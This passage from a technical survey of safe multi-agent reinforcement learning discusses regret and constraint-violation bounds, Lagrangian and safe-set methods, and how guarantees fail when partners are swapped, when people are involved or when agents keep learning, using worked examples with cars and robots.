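For competing agents, the strongest results are about totals or averages over a long run. Ding and colleagues' *Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* covers zero-sum games between two players who share a constraint. They write the game as a saddle-point problem, add the constraint with a multiplier, and let the players learn by optimistic exploration. After $T$ episodes, both the regret (the accumulated shortfall in performance) and the accumulated constraint violation are at most of order

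$$(|X| + |Y|)\, L \sqrt{T(|A| + |B|)} ,$$

where $L$ is the number of steps in an episode, $|X|$ and $|Y|$ are the numbers of states of the two players, and $|A|$ and $|B|$ are their numbers of actions.

Because the total violation grows with $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ episodes, the average per episode shrinks towards zero, though this can be slow. With 10 states and 2 actions for each player and 10 steps per episode, the bound on the total is $400\sqrt{T}$, ignoring constants. If each step can add at most 1 to the violation, the worst possible total is $10T$, and the bound is lower than that only after 1,600 episodes. The bound on the average falls below 1 per episode after 160,000 episodes, but it doesn't limit the violation in any particular episode. Each player also has its own state, which the opponent's actions don't alter, so neither can steer the other into danger as robot 2 did in the aisle.

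*The Lagrangian Method for Solving Constrained Markov Games* drops the zero-sum restriction and allows any number of agents with any rewards. The limits apply to the whole system. The method adds the same penalty, a multiplier $\lambda$ times the excess cost, to every agent's reward, making the game unconstrained. The agents play a Nash equilibrium of this game for a fixed number of steps, called an epoch. They then raise $\lambda$ if the measured cost was over the limit, lower it if the cost was under, and repeat with the new $\lambda$.

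Suppose the two cars meet repeatedly, car 1's cost is the system's cost, and the multiplier $\lambda$ changes by 0.1 times the excess. Car 1 gains $1 - 0.2\lambda$ by going and car 2 gains $1 - 0.4\lambda$ by cutting the corner, so car 1 stops going once $\lambda$ exceeds 5 and car 2 stops cutting the corner once $\lambda$ exceeds 2.5.

| Multiplier | Car 1 | Car 2 | Expected cost | Change in multiplier |
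|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 2.5 | goes | cuts the corner | 0.6 | +0.03 |
| 2.5 to 5 | goes | turns wide | 0.2 | −0.01 |
| above 5 | waits | turns wide | 0 | −0.03 |

The multiplier starts at zero and takes 84 epochs to pass 2.5, and during those epochs the expected cost is twice the limit. The multiplier then stays near 2.5. Car 2 cuts the corner in about one epoch out of four, so the cost averages (0.6 + 3 × 0.2) / 4 = 0.3, which is the limit. Because of the early excess, the average over the whole run approaches 0.3 only gradually and is still about 0.325 after 1,000 epochs.

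The paper's theorem provides this kind of guarantee. The long-run average cost is within the limit with probability 1, and the sequence of policies is an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could gain more than $\eta B^2/2$ on average by changing alone. Here $\eta$ is the step size of the multiplier and $B$ is the largest difference between a single step's cost and the limit. A smaller $\eta$ gives a closer approximation but a slower start. With $\eta = 0.01$, the cars would spend 834 epochs at twice the limit. The paper states that the result applies to the sequence and not to any policy it might settle on. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee to a designer who stops training and installs the latest policy, since that policy could be the one in four with a cost of 0.6.

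The theorem also assumes that each agent, whatever the others do, has some policy that satisfies every limit with some margin. Car 1 has no such policy when car 2 always cuts the corner, so the theorem doesn't cover the crossing. The method works there anyway because the shared penalty also applies to car 2 and makes it stop. The theorem further assumes an oracle that solves the unconstrained game in each epoch. The paper acknowledges that finding even an approximate Nash equilibrium is hard in one-shot games, and it doesn't address how much computation the oracle needs. Its test used a game in which all agents had the same interests, so it provides little evidence about how the method handles conflicting goals.

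A follow-up, *The Lagrangian Method for Solving Locally Constrained Markov Games*, gives each agent its own limits and multipliers, and its abstract claims convergence to a feasible Nash equilibrium that varies over time. That can't be true of every game, because with separate limits the two cars have no feasible equilibrium. Car 2's multiplier would stay at zero while car 1's grew without end. Any valid version of the result must assume that no agent can keep another over its limit, as car 2 does to car 1.

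### Limits in every state

Li and Azizan (2024), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium*, return to a shared reward but require safety in every state the team visits, instead of on average. They accept Gu and colleagues' claim that MACPO improves reward and stays within its limits at every iteration, but object that it has no proof of convergence.

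A state can meet the limit and still be hopeless. A robot one metre from a wall hasn't hit anything, but if it needs two metres to stop, it will. Li and Azizan therefore look for a controlled invariant set, a set of states in which the team can remain safe forever. If $h(x) \ge 0$ means that state $x$ is safe, they score a joint policy from a starting state $x_0$ by its worst future moment:

$$V_h(x_0) = \min_{t \ge 0}\; \gamma_h^{\,t+1}\, h(x_t) .$$

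The discount factor $\gamma_h$ is positive, so the score is non-negative exactly when every state along the way is safe.

Each agent has a safety policy and a task policy. The safety policy is trained only to raise $V_h$. The agents improve their safety policies one at a time, each using its predecessors' new versions. These updates never lower $V_h$ in any state, so the set of states known to be safe never shrinks. The task policy pursues reward only inside that set, where an agent may pick an action only if, given the others' actions, the team could still recover from the next state by switching to the safety policies. Outside the set, the agent copies its safety policy and ignores reward.

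Li and Azizan prove that an agent always has an allowed action and that a team that starts inside the known safe set never leaves it. For those starting states, the guarantee therefore covers every intermediate policy as well as the limit. The team converges to a generalized Nash equilibrium, and the reward never falls while the safe set stays the same.

The guarantee requires strong assumptions. The environment must be deterministic, and the exact algorithm has to evaluate the safety score in every state, including dangerous ones. This makes the algorithm closer to planning with a known model than to learning by trial and error. The safe set also starts out empty, and a team that begins outside it has no guarantee of safety.

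With eight agents and five actions each, updating one agent at a time requires comparing 40 options per state instead of 390,625 joint actions. But it can miss safe states. Suppose two robots are carrying a load towards a pillar and can avoid it only if both steer left or both steer right. If both robots' safety policies go straight, neither can avoid the pillar by steering alone, so the algorithm would classify the state as unsafe. Li and Azizan therefore call the set of safe states their algorithm finds the "maximal identifiable" set.

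Their neural-network version, multi-agent dual actor-critic (MADAC), keeps the two policies but can't compute the sets of allowed actions when actions are continuous. It uses a Lagrange multiplier for each agent instead, and the proofs no longer apply. They tested it with five seeds on six tasks, in each of which two to four agents control the joints of one simulated robot. MADAC earned much more reward than MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian and generally broke the limits less often. On the Ant tasks its reward was comparable to that of HASAC, an algorithm that ignores safety. But MADAC did not keep the exact algorithm's safety during learning. Early in training on HalfCheetah, both MADAC and MAPPO-Lagrangian learned to run fast and violated the limits heavily, while the slower MACPO violated them less.

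### A partner from another team

All of these methods assume that the agents that act together also learned together. Theorem 4.4 covers only the joint policies that Algorithm 1 produces. In that algorithm, each agent's update takes its actual teammates' policies into account. Replacing one teammate after training creates a joint policy that the algorithm has not checked.

The damage can be large even if both agents come from teams that work perfectly on their own. At the robots' crossing, the best feasible joint policy gives one robot priority, and the choice of robot is arbitrary. Suppose one training run gives priority to A and another gives it to B. If a warehouse manager then combines A from the first run with B from the second, both robots will act as if they have priority and could collide.

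| Robot A from | Robot B from | A goes | B goes | Expected cost to each | Team reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| run 1 | run 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| run 2 | run 2 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| run 1 | run 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| run 2 | run 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.6 |

In the third row, each robot expects the other to give way, and they collide every time. This row also has the highest reward, so a manager who tracked only deliveries would see an improvement.

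Agents can also depart from their trained behaviour without being replaced. In *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026) found that disturbing some agents' observations after training can raise the team's safety cost without greatly reducing its reward.

Li and Azizan tested each agent only with the partners it had trained with, so their results don't show how safe it would be with others. Measuring this would take little extra work. Five training runs of a two-agent team allow 25 pairings, 20 of which combine agents from different runs. A researcher could run each pairing without further training and compare each agent's cost with its limit. Swapping agents between runs when they control limbs of the same robot would be a start, but robots with separate bodies would be a better test.

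### People, and agents that keep learning

The algorithm can treat a person as part of the environment, with no change to the robots' guarantees, if the person's action probabilities depend only on the state and stay the same during and after training. People break these conditions because they remember earlier encounters. Someone who has seen a robot give way several times may stop looking. At the robots' crossing, the expected cost is within the limit if the robot and the person each go half the time, but it rises to 0.4 if the person grows bolder and goes 80% of the time. To describe this, the model would have to include the person's memory of past meetings in the state, and the robot can't observe that memory.

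Estimating the advantages is also a problem. Few people would walk in front of a half-trained robot for the thousands of steps in each batch, so a designer would probably train with a simulated person. The estimated costs would then be those of the simulation rather than of interactions with real people.

An agent that keeps learning after the others have stopped violates the assumption that every agent follows the update rule. Suppose A always goes, B goes 30% of the time, and B keeps updating to increase reward, with MACPO's KL limit of 0.0065 but no cost limit. After about four updates, each within the trust region, B goes more than half the time and A's expected cost is about 0.52.

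An agent may also learn to exploit the others' safety rules. Suppose the two cars use the common multiplier, but car 2 ignores the prescribed policy and cuts the corner 70% of the time, however high the multiplier gets. The cost stays over the limit as long as car 1 goes, so the multiplier climbs to 5, where car 1 starts to wait. The multiplier then stays near 5, and car 1 goes in about one epoch out of ten. The long-run cost still averages 0.3, but car 2 earns 0.7 instead of 0.25 and car 1 earns 0.1 instead of 1. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because its definition of equilibrium holds the other agents' sequence of policies fixed while one agent changes. Here car 1's policies respond to the multiplier, and car 2 benefits from that response.

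One way to prepare for unpredictable partners is to plan for the worst case. *Robust Constrained Markov Games* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lets the environment's transition probabilities vary adversarially and looks for an equilibrium that stays within its limits under any of these variations. Computing the exact equilibrium is intractable, so the paper solves a relaxed version, proves that it has a solution, and recovers the exact equilibrium when the relaxation is tight. The experiment uses a small grid world, and the existence proof covers the equilibrium but not the policies that agents try while learning.

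An unfamiliar car 2 looks to car 1 like a change in the environment, so a designer could in principle include car 2's possible behaviours in the worst case. A wider range of behaviours leaves car 1 with fewer feasible policies. If the range includes always cutting the corner, car 1 has no feasible policy under a limit of 0.3. Under a limit of 0.4, its only feasible policy is to always wait.
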